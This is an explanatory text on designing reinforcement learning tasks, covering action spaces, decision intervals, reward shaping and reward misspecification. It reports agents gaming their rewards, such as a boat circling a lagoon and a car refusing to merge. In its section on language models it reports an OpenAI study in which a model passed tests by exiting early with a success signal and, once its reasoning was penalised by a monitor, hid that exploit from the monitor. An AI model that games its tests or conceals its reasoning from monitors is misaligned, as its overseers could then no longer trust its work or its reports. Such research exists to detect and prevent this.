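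Replacing the turn buttons with continuous mouse movement prevented learning in all but the simplest Doom task. This result does not hold for reinforcement learning in general, since the walking robots in Reda and colleagues' experiments all used continuous actions and learned to walk.

The strategy game StarCraft II has hundreds of basic commands, which combine with parameters such as a position on the screen to give up to billions of possible actions. At any moment many commands are unavailable, and choosing one does nothing. Kanervisto and colleagues tried masking, which sets the probability of choosing unavailable commands to zero. They also tried removing every command that a task did not need.

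When the task was to train as many soldiers as possible, masking was crucial for learning, and removing the unneeded commands then improved the final performance considerably. When the task was to gather resources, both changes helped, and removing commands made learning much faster. Neither change made a difference on two simpler tasks, collecting objects and winning a small battle. Masking is safer because it blocks only commands that would have no effect, so the agent loses almost nothing. Removing a command permanently is safe only if the designer is right that the agent will never need it.

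Giving agents all 18 joystick actions, rather than only those that did something in the game, made no clear difference on average across six Atari games. In the racing game Enduro, agents did better with the full set, although the extra actions offered nothing new. In Castro's later experiments with DQN, the choice could have a large effect. The two studies used different algorithms and selections of games, so the average result from the first may not hold for a new game or algorithm.

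Turning button combinations into single actions brought no clear benefit and scales badly. Ten on-off buttons have 1,024 combinations, and seven robot joints with 11 settings each have about 19.5 million. The number of combined actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Refaei Afshar and colleagues note that when designers replace continuous controls with fixed settings, finer settings give more precision but a larger set of actions.

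For a new environment, Kanervisto and colleagues recommend starting with only the necessary actions and replacing continuous controls with a few fixed settings. If the agent learns, they suggest adding removed actions back to improve its performance.

The order makes sense because a limited policy gives the designer a score to improve, while an agent that learns nothing gives little indication of what to change. But the designer still has to carry out the second half of the rule, because a learning curve that rises and levels off looks like success even when the setup limits the agent to a low score.

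It also takes some knowledge to say which actions are necessary. In *Data-Driven Evaluation of Training Action Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh and Dutta, 2022), an agent adjusted the processors and memory of a cloud computer to bring down its load. Ghosh and Dutta built the agent's action set from five machine sizes and then left out one at a time:

| Machine sizes in the action set | Steps to bring the load down |
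|---|---|
| All five | 21 |
| All except the smallest | 13 |
| All except the second smallest | 16 |
| All except any one of the three largest | Never succeeded |

The two smaller machines were a hindrance, and the three larger ones were essential. Ghosh and Dutta give only one result for each set, so the difference between 13 and 16 may be due to chance, but the failures are hard to explain that way. This kind of test takes little computation with five options, but the number of training runs becomes a problem when there are hundreds.

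### Torques or target positions

Robot designers face a less obvious choice, because several sets of actions can control the same motors. A policy can directly set the torque, the turning force at each joint. Or it can choose a target angle and leave the torque to a simple controller:

torque = Kp × (target angle − current angle) − Kd × current speed

Kp sets how strongly the controller pulls the joint towards its target, and Kd sets how strongly it resists movement. A policy can also set a target speed.

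Peng and van de Panne (2016), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, compared torques, target angles, target speeds and simulated muscle activations as actions for figures that learned to imitate a recorded gait, and found that target angles did better than torques. Reda and colleagues later tested walkers that had no gait to imitate, and found that target angles often led to faster progress at first but sometimes to a lower final reward.

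One reason was that a constant set of target angles keeps the robot standing still, and the reward included a bonus for not falling over, so the agent could easily learn to do only that. Reda and colleagues also point out that the designers of these benchmarks had tuned the starting positions and rewards for torque control. Comparing action spaces under a fixed reward may therefore favour the one the reward was tuned for.

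Eßer, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Action Space Design in Reinforcement Learning for Robot Motor Skills*, examined why the choice matters. They wrote the common options as versions of one formula, in which the torque is a weighted sum of the joint's angle, its speed, the policy's current output and its past outputs. Choosing an action space then amounts to choosing the weights. They trained policies with 100 combinations of weights on two robots: Go1, which has four legs, and evoBOT, which balances on two wheels. Eßer (2025), in the dissertation *Guided Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Control*, gives the full results, scaled so that the best combination for each robot scores 1:

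| Robot | Best score without position feedback | Best score with position feedback |
|---|---|---|
| evoBOT (two wheels) | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Go1 (four legs) | 0.61 | 1.00 |

With position feedback, the torque depends on the current joint angle, as it does when the actions are target angles. This suits Go1, whose legs move back and forth around a standing pose and have to hold up its weight, but it hinders evoBOT, whose wheels have to keep turning. Although position control was the best kind of action space for Go1, one version with position feedback and strong resistance to movement scored 0.04. A designer who tried only that version would have rejected position control for the robot.

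Such a difference may come from a lower ceiling or from a learning gap, and the robots' early behaviour suggests that it is often the latter. An untrained network's outputs are more or less random. Used as target angles, they make a four-legged robot shift around a standing pose, but used as torques, they make it wriggle and fall over. The two action choices therefore give the agent very different experience from the start.

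Eßer and colleagues tested this by changing only the policy's starting behaviour. They trained a torque policy to produce the same torques as an untrained policy that set target angles. The torque policy had learned nothing about walking, but its random movements now resembled those of the other policy. They then trained it by reinforcement learning as usual. On Go1 it performed almost as well as position control, so most of the difference there was a learning gap. When they did the reverse for evoBOT, the position policy improved somewhat but still performed much worse than the torque policy. On some other tasks the starting behaviour seemed to matter less.

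They conclude that much of the practical effect of an action space comes from the initial policy and from what happens between the policy's decisions. The Lamarr Institute's *Action Space Design* (2025), a summary by Eßer and Margolis, adds that a good policy trained with one action space can often be converted to another with similar results. In those cases, the best performance possible with each action space must also be similar. It is therefore worth watching the untrained robot move before starting a long run, because a robot that falls over immediately may need different actions or a different starting policy.

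Researchers had gone years without agreeing on how best to choose an action space for robot arms. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports more than 13,000 trials on real robots, finds considerable differences in performance between action spaces, and recommends choices for various situations. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares action spaces for agents that learn from camera images in simulation and then control a real arm, because an earlier comprehensive comparison had stayed in simulation and used exact positions as observations.

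Designers can also simplify actions too much. In the excavator study, the policy chose the parameters of a whole digging movement. When the designers fixed the horizontal position of the dig using the centre of the obstacle, which seemed reasonable, the success rate fell by about 40%.

### How often the agent decides

The decision interval is part of the choice of actions. Repeating a 1-degree turn ten times before deciding again is the same as having a 10-degree turn. In the earlier example, this reduces the random search from 20,000 small turns to 216 decisions, or 2,160 small turns. But the agent can no longer stop partway through the ten turns. Longer intervals generally let the agent explore further and leave fewer decisions to credit for each outcome, but they also make reactions slower and control coarser.

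Reda and colleagues varied the interval for five simulated walkers by repeating each action a fixed number of times:

| Simulated robot | Best number of repeats |
|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 1 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 1 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2 |
| Humanoid | 3 or 4 |
| HalfCheetah | Little difference |

For the hopper and the two-legged walker, an interval of 1 was the shortest tested, so a shorter one might have been better. Because the algorithm updated its networks once per decision, longer intervals also meant fewer updates in the same simulated time. Some of the poor results with long intervals may therefore come from less training rather than slower reactions.

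The evoBOT shows both limits on a single robot. Eßer tried between 25 and 500 decisions per second. Balancing required at least 100, and 200 worked best. Eßer suggests that at 500 or more, so little changes between decisions that the randomness of learning can obscure the change. Eßer and Margolis generally advise running the policy often and not skipping steps. This is sensible for robots that have to keep their balance, but the humanoid in the table learned best with fewer decisions.

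The best interval between decisions can also depend on how performance is measured. *SpeedTuning* (2026) trains a small policy to choose how fast a robot carries out a task it has already learned. The robot worked faster when the policy made a decision every 5 steps but succeeded more often when it made one every 25 steps, so the designers chose 10 as a compromise.

In Atari benchmarks, the standard is for the agent to choose an action every four frames, though an earlier version used five. Castro found that changing this interval had a large effect on DQN's scores. Agents tested on the same game at different intervals are therefore solving different problems.

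A designer can let the agent choose the interval instead of fixing it. *Select before Act* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. The agent can commit in advance to repeating an action a set number of times, or it can decide at every step whether to continue the previous action. Deciding at every step is more flexible in an emergency because the agent can stop as soon as something changes.

The set of actions grows again if the agent also chooses how long each one lasts. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026), a study of fighting games, compares fixed durations of 4, 8, 16 and 60 frames with durations that the agent selects. An agent that picks a move and one of five durations as a single action has five times as many actions to learn about. In preliminary tests, it did no better than an agent that chose the two separately, and the designers did not try the combined choice with more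 durations.

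## Writing the reward

Once the observations and actions are fixed, the reward determines which policies training favours. The task metric is often too sparse to learn from, but a denser reward can change which policy is optimal.

### Sparse and dense rewards

Suppose a robot has to make ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. It earns 1 point for completing the task and nothing otherwise. A robot that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). Every other attempt has a return of 0, so failing at the last choice counts the same as failing at the first. Müller and Kudenko (2026) note in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that even after the first success, the agent still has to work out which parts of the attempt were responsible for it.

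Sparse rewards can work when the informative event happens often by chance. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes a simulated rider that could turn the handlebars and shift its weight, and whose only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In one run, none of the first 151 rides got further than 7 metres. Across 40 agents, the rider fell about 500 times on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds. An untrained rider falls within moments, so every attempt provided some information. With a reward for reaching a distant place instead, the same rider would probably have learned nothing for a long time.

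Randløv also sees an advantage in such rewards, because the designer only has to know which situations are good or bad, not what to do in them. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned from more than a million games against itself and came to play one opening position differently from the experts. Analysis showed that the program's move was better. Rewarding the program for playing like an expert would have trained it not to make that move.

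A dense reward, such as points for getting closer to a goal, gives the agent frequent feedback, but the designer has to know what counts as progress.

### Should a reward state only the goal?

Knox, in the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, restates Sutton and Barto's rule for rewards as "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and compares three rewards for an agent that should reach a goal on a grid in as few moves as possible:

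| Reward for each move | What the return measures |
|---|---|
| −1 until the agent reaches the goal | Minus the number of moves |
| 1 for a move towards the goal, otherwise 0 | The number of moves towards the goal |
| 0 for a move towards the goal, otherwise −1 | Minus the number of moves in other directions |

The first return is the only one the designer wants to maximise. Under the second reward and with no discounting, the agent does best by never arriving, since it can keep stepping away from the goal and back towards it, earning a point every second move. The third reward leads to the right behaviour if the designer knows which moves lead to the goal. If someone moves the goal, or a wall turns out to block the direct route, this reward penalises the moves the agent needs to make.

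Small changes to a correct reward can also make it wrong. If the designer adds 2 to every reward in the first row, each move earns 1 point and the agent scores highest by staying away from the goal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is safe. Knox notes that adding a constant is also safe if all possible attempts from a given state have the same length, but this is rarely true of tasks with a goal or a way to fail.

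Knox reports that Sutton and Barto recommend putting hints about good behaviour into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates, rather than into the reward.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a different standard (the Barto is the same one). They judged a reward by how well an agent does when it learns from that reward. The designer's own objective, which they called fitness, stays separate. The optimal reward is then

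r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

Here R is the set of candidate rewards. The history h is everything that happens while a particular agent learns with reward r in an environment drawn at random from those of interest, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. Since the history includes the agent's early mistakes, the optimal reward depends on the learning algorithm and on how long the agent has to learn.

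Singh, Lewis and Barto tested the idea on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Eating relieved hunger for one step, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After drinking, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The agent used Q-learning for 75,000 steps. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst.

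Many of these rewards led to higher fitness than any reward based on fitness alone. The best one was:

| Agent's condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The important difference is between the first two rows. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst while the agent was hungry, and the best penalty was 0.04. Some larger penalties produced agents that were hardly ever thirsty but did not eat often enough. Few designers would find these numbers by thinking about the task.

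Drinking contributes nothing to fitness by itself. With unlimited experience, Q-learning should discover that water makes eating possible, so the thirst penalty mainly made up for what the agent could not learn in 75,000 steps. In a second experiment, food came in boxes that the agent had to open, and in one version there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward in that version favoured opening boxes. Agents trained on it had learned to open them by the time food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

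These results address a different problem from Sutton and Barto's rule more than they refute it. The rule guards against a reward gap, while Singh, Lewis and Barto were reducing a learning gap. They could do this safely because they had a separate measure of fitness and could score thousands of reward functions against it. A designer who has only one function, which mixes goals with hints, has no separate measure to check it against.

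Knox therefore recommends writing a reward without hints first and adding any shaping as a separate term. The designer can then plot both returns during training and notice if one rises while the other falls. A review by Knox and co-workers of 19 papers on self-driving cars suggests that separating the terms is uncommon. Thirteen of the papers used shaping, including eight that the reviewers examined most closely. None of those eight identified which part of the reward was shaping, and three reported their results as the total reward earned.

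### A loop worth more than the goal

A small example shows the danger of adding hints to the reward. Suppose an agent has to cross a map to reach a goal worth 10 points. Many attempts start far from the goal, so the designer adds 1 point for every arrival at a marker along the route. The goal is five moves from the marker, but the agent can also leave the marker and return to it in four moves.

An agent at the marker can go straight to the goal and receive 10 points on the fifth move, which has a return of

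10γ⁴

It can also go round the loop forever and receive 1 point on every fourth move:

γ³ + γ⁷ + γ¹¹ + … = γ³/(1 − γ⁴)

With γ = 0.99, looping is worth 24.6 and reaching the goal 9.6, so the best policy never reaches the goal. With γ = 0.9, looping is worth 2.1 and reaching the goal 6.6, so the best policy goes to the goal. The best policy changes at about γ = 0.973, which a designer would be unlikely to guess from the map.

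The obvious repairs each have a drawback. Raising the goal reward above 25.6 would make the goal worth more than the loop at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.999 the reward would have to exceed 250. Reducing γ to 0.9 makes the loop unattractive but also makes distant goals almost worthless. Rewarding the agent only once for reaching the marker works, but the state must then include whether the agent has already been there, and the agent must be able to observe this.

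### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is typically higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the normal reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

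The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by moving back. Over three moves, the extra rewards with their discounts add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, so after n moves the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the agent continues forever, the first term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer makes the first term zero by setting the final state's potential to zero. In both cases the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy from that state gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

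For the map with the loop, the designer can replace the bonus with a potential of 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. At γ = 0.99, arriving at the marker then earns 0.99 and leaving it costs 1. The returns from the marker are:

| Reward | Loop forever | Go to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0 | 9.6 |
| Goal, plus 1 for every arrival at the marker | 24.6 | 9.6 |
| Goal, plus a potential of 1 at the marker | −1.0 | 8.6 |

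The potential lowers both returns by exactly 1, and the goal keeps its lead of 9.6.

Even though every policy's return shifts by the same amount, the agent can learn faster because it gets useful feedback from its first move, before it has ever reached the goal. Suppose the potential is minus the number of moves to the goal. From five moves away, a step towards the goal earns 5 − 0.99 × 4 = 1.04, and a step away earns 5 − 0.99 × 6 = −0.94.

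Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can make the best policy suboptimal in some environment. A designer who uses a different kind of bonus therefore has to know something about the environment that makes the bonus safe.

### Where the guarantee stops

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of whatever reward it is added to, including a faulty one. If the designer leaves the marker bonus in place and also adds the potential, looping is still worth more than reaching the goal (23.6 versus 8.6).

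Designers can easily forget to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals, the first with a reward of 0 and the second with a reward of 100. If the first goal has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, then without discounting the agent receives a total of 1,000 for reaching the first and 110 for reaching the second. The potential would normally be subtracted on the agent's next move, but the episode has already ended. If both potentials are set to zero, the totals are 0 and 100 again.

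Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the condition to episodes that a time limit cuts off. In one of their grid tasks, each move cost 1 point and γ was 0.95. They had lowered all the potentials by 20 to offset the cost of moving, so ending an episode in any way earned roughly 20 points. Some agents learned the route to the goal very quickly. Others got stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time. (An algorithm that keeps bootstrapping past the time limit treats the episode as unfinished, so there the ordinary formula should still apply.)

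The guarantee also covers only the best policy, which training may take a long time to find. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents that store a separate value for each state and action. One receives potential-based rewards, while the other instead starts with a value that is higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. If both have the same experiences, their values change by the same amount at every update. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between values in the same state, so under these rules the two agents also behave identically.

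For such agents, potential-based shaping has the same effect as setting the initial value estimates, which Sutton and Barto recommend for giving hints. It also has the same weakness, which is that the agent has to unlearn bad estimates. Wiewiora cites results showing that when initial values are too low, the time needed to find a distant goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Even a perfect potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the highest achievable return from each state as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Every correct move then earns 0 and every wrong one earns less, so the agent should only have to find the moves that earn 0. When all its initial action values were 0, it learned quickly. When they were 1, each action looked worse as soon as the agent tried it, so it had to keep trying all the others. When they were −1, a wrong action could look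 better after one try, and the agent would then repeat it. The agent had not learned the route after 100,000 steps in either of the last two cases.

They propose adding a constant to the potentials of all non-terminal states to compensate for the initial values. This is easy for a small table, but a neural network's initial values are harder to know, and its values for unvisited states change during training.

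Potential-based shaping can have only a modest benefit in large problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it made learning only marginally faster. But it was much less sensitive to the size of the shaping terms, so it was easier to tune. Easier tuning may help a designer who works by trial and error more than faster learning does.

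Someone also has to supply the potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026) used a small vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The model compared pairs of images from the task and picked the one in each pair closer to a written goal, and a second network learned a potential from these choices. The reward for reaching the goal was 1, and they kept the potential below 0.9. The potential of the state before the goal is subtracted from the reward for the last move, so a larger potential could have made that reward negative. Small models make more mistakes in such comparisons, but these affect only how fast the agent learns, not which policy is best. On simulated robot tasks, the agent needed less experience with this method.

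All this applies to a single learner; when several learn together, shaping can change which equilibrium they reach.

### A bicycle, a boat and a robot arm

Booth and colleagues found that experts tend to judge rewards one step at a time. Three well-known failures involve rewards that seemed reasonable when judged this way.

In Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), a simulated rider had to balance and ride to a goal. In early experiments, the designers rewarded the rider for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles near its starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

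Suppose a step towards the goal earns 1 point and the agent alternates between steps towards and away from it. With γ = 0.99, doing this forever is worth 50.3 points if steps away earn nothing and 0.5 if they lose 1 point. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a set of test environments, uses the second kind of reward, in which the agent gains points in proportion to how much closer it gets and loses them in proportion to how much farther away it moves. The remaining 0.5 comes from discounting, because each gain arrives one step before the matching loss. The formula with γΦ(s′) removes this as well, so alternating forever is worth no more than standing still.

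The second case is a boat in the video game CoastRunners. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes how researchers wanted the boat to finish a race and used the game's score as the reward. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, not directly by making progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more on average than human players. This is the same problem as the loop with the marker, but here the researchers had used the game's existing score without adding hints of their own. That score worked as a measure of success for people who were already trying to win the race.

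Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind described the third in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017). A simulated robot arm had to stack one toy brick on another. Part of the reward depended on the height of the first brick's bottom face, which is high when the brick is stacked. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which also raises its bottom face and is much easier than lifting and stacking it.

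The height measurement had the same value when the agent succeeded as when it flipped the brick, and no loop was involved. Using the height as a potential instead of a reward would have helped, because the agent would then have gained nothing overall from flipping the brick. It would still have been rewarded at first for flipping it.

In all three cases the agent did well by the reward it received. More training or a better algorithm would not have helped.

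### More capable agents and faulty rewards

As with the can-collecting robot, learning a faulty reward more thoroughly can make an agent worse at its job. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied this in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on a separate "true" reward that represented the designer's goal. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000.

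The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly, as agents above a certain size switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, a learned policy controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey, but the written reward was for high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and never merge.

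In a made-up example, one car waits while 19 others drive at 30 metres per second, so the average speed is 28.5. If the car merges and all 20 have to drive at 27, the average drops to 27. The written reward is therefore higher when the car waits, even though its passengers never arrive.

Pan and colleagues sorted the faults into three kinds:

| Fault in the written reward | Cases | Cases where the true reward fell |
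|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| A different quantity used for the same idea | 4 | 3 |
| Right quantity, measured only in part of the area | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases that the researchers constructed themselves are too few to estimate how common each fault is. But it makes sense that slightly wrong weights are often less harmful than rewarding the wrong quantity, because the agent still has some reason to pursue everything the designer wanted.

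The faulty reward did no harm in one Riverraid task. It rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised their game score. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

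The agent's actions and observations mattered as well as its network size. When the agents controlling traffic could choose their acceleration more precisely, the written reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly. Better observations and finer actions can only raise the best result an agent could achieve, but an agent trained on a faulty reward may use them to move further away from what the designer wants.

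An early rise in both the written reward and the true reward is weak evidence that the written reward is right. The two were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases. In another Riverraid task, both improved early in training before the true reward began to fall. A designer who checked only a small agent or a short run could have concluded that the written reward was fine.

Designers can avoid choosing weights for some requirements by writing them as constraints, which are limits that the policy must stay within however much reward it could earn by breaking them. Roy developed a framework for this, but concluded that no single way of specifying rewards suits every application.

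### Language models and tests

Companies now train language models to program in a similar way. The model writes code, automatic tests run it, and the model receives a reward if the code passes. This reward follows Sutton and Barto's rule, since it measures an outcome and contains no hints about how to write the program. But the designer wants a program that works, and tests can check only some of what that requires.

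*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), a report from OpenAI, describes how one of the company's most capable models, while being trained on such tasks, found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. For example, it made the program exit with a success signal before the tests had run. The model often wrote down its plan in the reasoning before its answer, so a second model that read this reasoning could detect many of the cases.

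Baker and colleagues then added a penalty to the reward whenever the second model flagged the reasoning. With strong enough training on this combined reward, the first model continued to exploit the tests but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, which made the exploits harder to detect. They recommended against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning, so that people can still use it to find out what the model has learned from the reward.

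## Revising by trial and error: what the experiments found

When an agent exploits its reward or learns nothing from it, the designer changes something and trains again. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return, while the designer acts as a second optimiser, adjusting the specification to raise the task metric. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) describes the same arrangement as an inner loop that trains a policy and an outer loop that picks the reward weights and the algorithm's settings.

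An agent may take millions of steps in a training run, but the person revising its states, actions and rewards gets only one result from that run. The person therefore tries few specifications, judges them from noisy results and stops when the agent looks good enough.

In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 18 had judged the results by watching the trained agent's behaviour, 15 by plotting a performance metric during training and 6 by plotting the return (they could give several answers). Seven had caught the agent exploiting a loophole. When performance levelled off too low, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings.

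### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Someone who keeps revising a reward until the agent does well may end up fitting it to the learning algorithm as much as to the task. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting. Let D₁ be the algorithm and settings that the designer tests with, and D the wider range with which the reward ought to work. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

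mean M with r₁ > mean M with r₂, when training uses D₁

mean M with r₁ < mean M with r₂, on average over D

where M is the task metric. To find out how common this is, they used Hungry Thirsty, a version of the grid with food and water on which Singh, Lewis and Barto had compared rewards. The rules are the same (a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with a 10% chance on each step), but an episode lasts 200 steps. The task metric is again the number of steps without hunger, called "fed steps" below.

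Each reward function in this experiment consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped combinations that obviously favoured the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each function for 2,000 episodes and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent fed during training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates) and ranked the functions again.

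They also compared four algorithms: Q-learning and three that use neural networks (DDQN, PPO and A2C). The three neural-network algorithms take longer to train, so this comparison covered only 107 rewards, all written by people.

| Settings compared | Rewards | Rank correlation | Pairs of rewards in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
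| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 | 46% to 50% |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, shown in the last column. A reward that beats another at γ = 0.99 has only slightly more than a 50% chance of also beating it at γ = 0.8. The PPO and A2C rankings agree somewhat more, perhaps because both algorithms adjust the policy directly while the other two estimate the value of each action.

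These numbers probably exaggerate the problem a little, because each score is an average of only ten noisy runs and noise pushes a rank correlation towards zero. So Booth and colleagues retrained agents 1,000 times on some of the rewards. The table shows fed steps per episode for three of these rewards, calculated from the midpoints of the reported ranges.

| Reward when hungry and thirsty / only hungry / only thirsty / neither | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 |
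|---|---|---|---|
| −1 / −1 / −1 / 0.1 | 6 | 47 | not given |
| −0.05 / −0.1 / 1 / 0.5 | 50 | 41 | 5 |
| −0.05 / −0.05 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 49 | 54 | 50 |

The reward in the first row fails at γ = 0.99 and works at 0.8. One possible reason is that the agent loses a point on almost every step before it learns to eat, so the values it has to learn can be as low as −100 at γ = 0.99 but only −5 at γ = 0.8. If its estimates start near 0, it will spend a long time trying every alternative, as in Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments.

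The second reward probably fails at γ = 0.5 for a different reason. Suppose a hungry, thirsty agent is at the water and the food is five moves away. If it stays thirsty forever, it receives −0.05 per step, for a return of −0.1. If it drinks and then walks to the food, it receives −0.1 per step on the way, and discounting reduces the value of the food to about 0.03 by the time it eats. That return is about −0.16, so the best policy is never to drink. Changing γ has therefore created a reward gap. The learning rate and the algorithm cannot change which policy is best, so the disagreements they cause are learning gaps.

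The third reward works at all three discount factors. It gives 0.55 more for a fed step than for a hungry one and ignores thirst. Since every episode has the same length, it has the same best policy as the task metric. This reward had the highest score of all 5,196 at γ = 0.99, and the metric itself was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C.

A reward without hints was hard to improve on here, but it was not always the best. At the higher learning rate, training with the third reward produced 27 fed steps per episode. Training with a reward that gave 1 for being fed but thirsty and 0.05 for being fed and not thirsty produced 38, although that reward makes little sense as a description of the task.

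Overfitting does harm only when the algorithm changes, as when a team moves to a newer one but keeps the old reward, or when researchers compare two algorithms on a reward tuned with one of them. Booth and colleagues point out that removing part of an algorithm may lower its score only because the designer tuned the reward with that part in place.

### Thirty designers, one hour each

Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards. They gave 30 participants 55 minutes to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. Participants chose the four reward numbers, one of the three neural-network algorithms and its settings. They could see plots of fed steps and of the return under their own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. The ten best entries earned a bonus of $10.

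Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. On the researchers' computer, a full training run took about 3 minutes with DDQN and almost 9 with A2C, so the session had time for at most 17 consecutive full runs with DDQN or 6 with A2C. All three algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, yet 97% of the participants added shaping.

The researchers then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the task metric as the best policy for the task. Twenty-five of the 30 rewards passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) failed to specify the task in at least one layout.

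Trial and error could easily miss this. The program drew a new layout for each new agent, and 4 of the 12 possible layouts have food and water in opposite corners. A participant who trained only the required minimum of three agents had a 30% chance of not seeing any of those four.

A participant labelled P25 submitted this reward:

| Agent's condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
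| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1.0 |

P25 had reasoned that the last condition was the best, the first was the worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The reward values match this order exactly, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink forever, which scores 0 on the task metric.

Suppose the food is nine moves from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids. An agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty has on average ten steps with a reward of 0.3 for every step with a reward of −1, or about 0.18 per step. An agent that walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and then walks back spends about seven steps of each trip thirsty and fewer than four fed, because it often gets thirsty on the way. A hungry and thirsty step earns 1.3 points less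 than the 0.3 for waiting at the water without thirst, while a fed step without thirst earns only 0.7 more. This agent therefore averages about −0.08 per step, even though it is fed 23% of the time.

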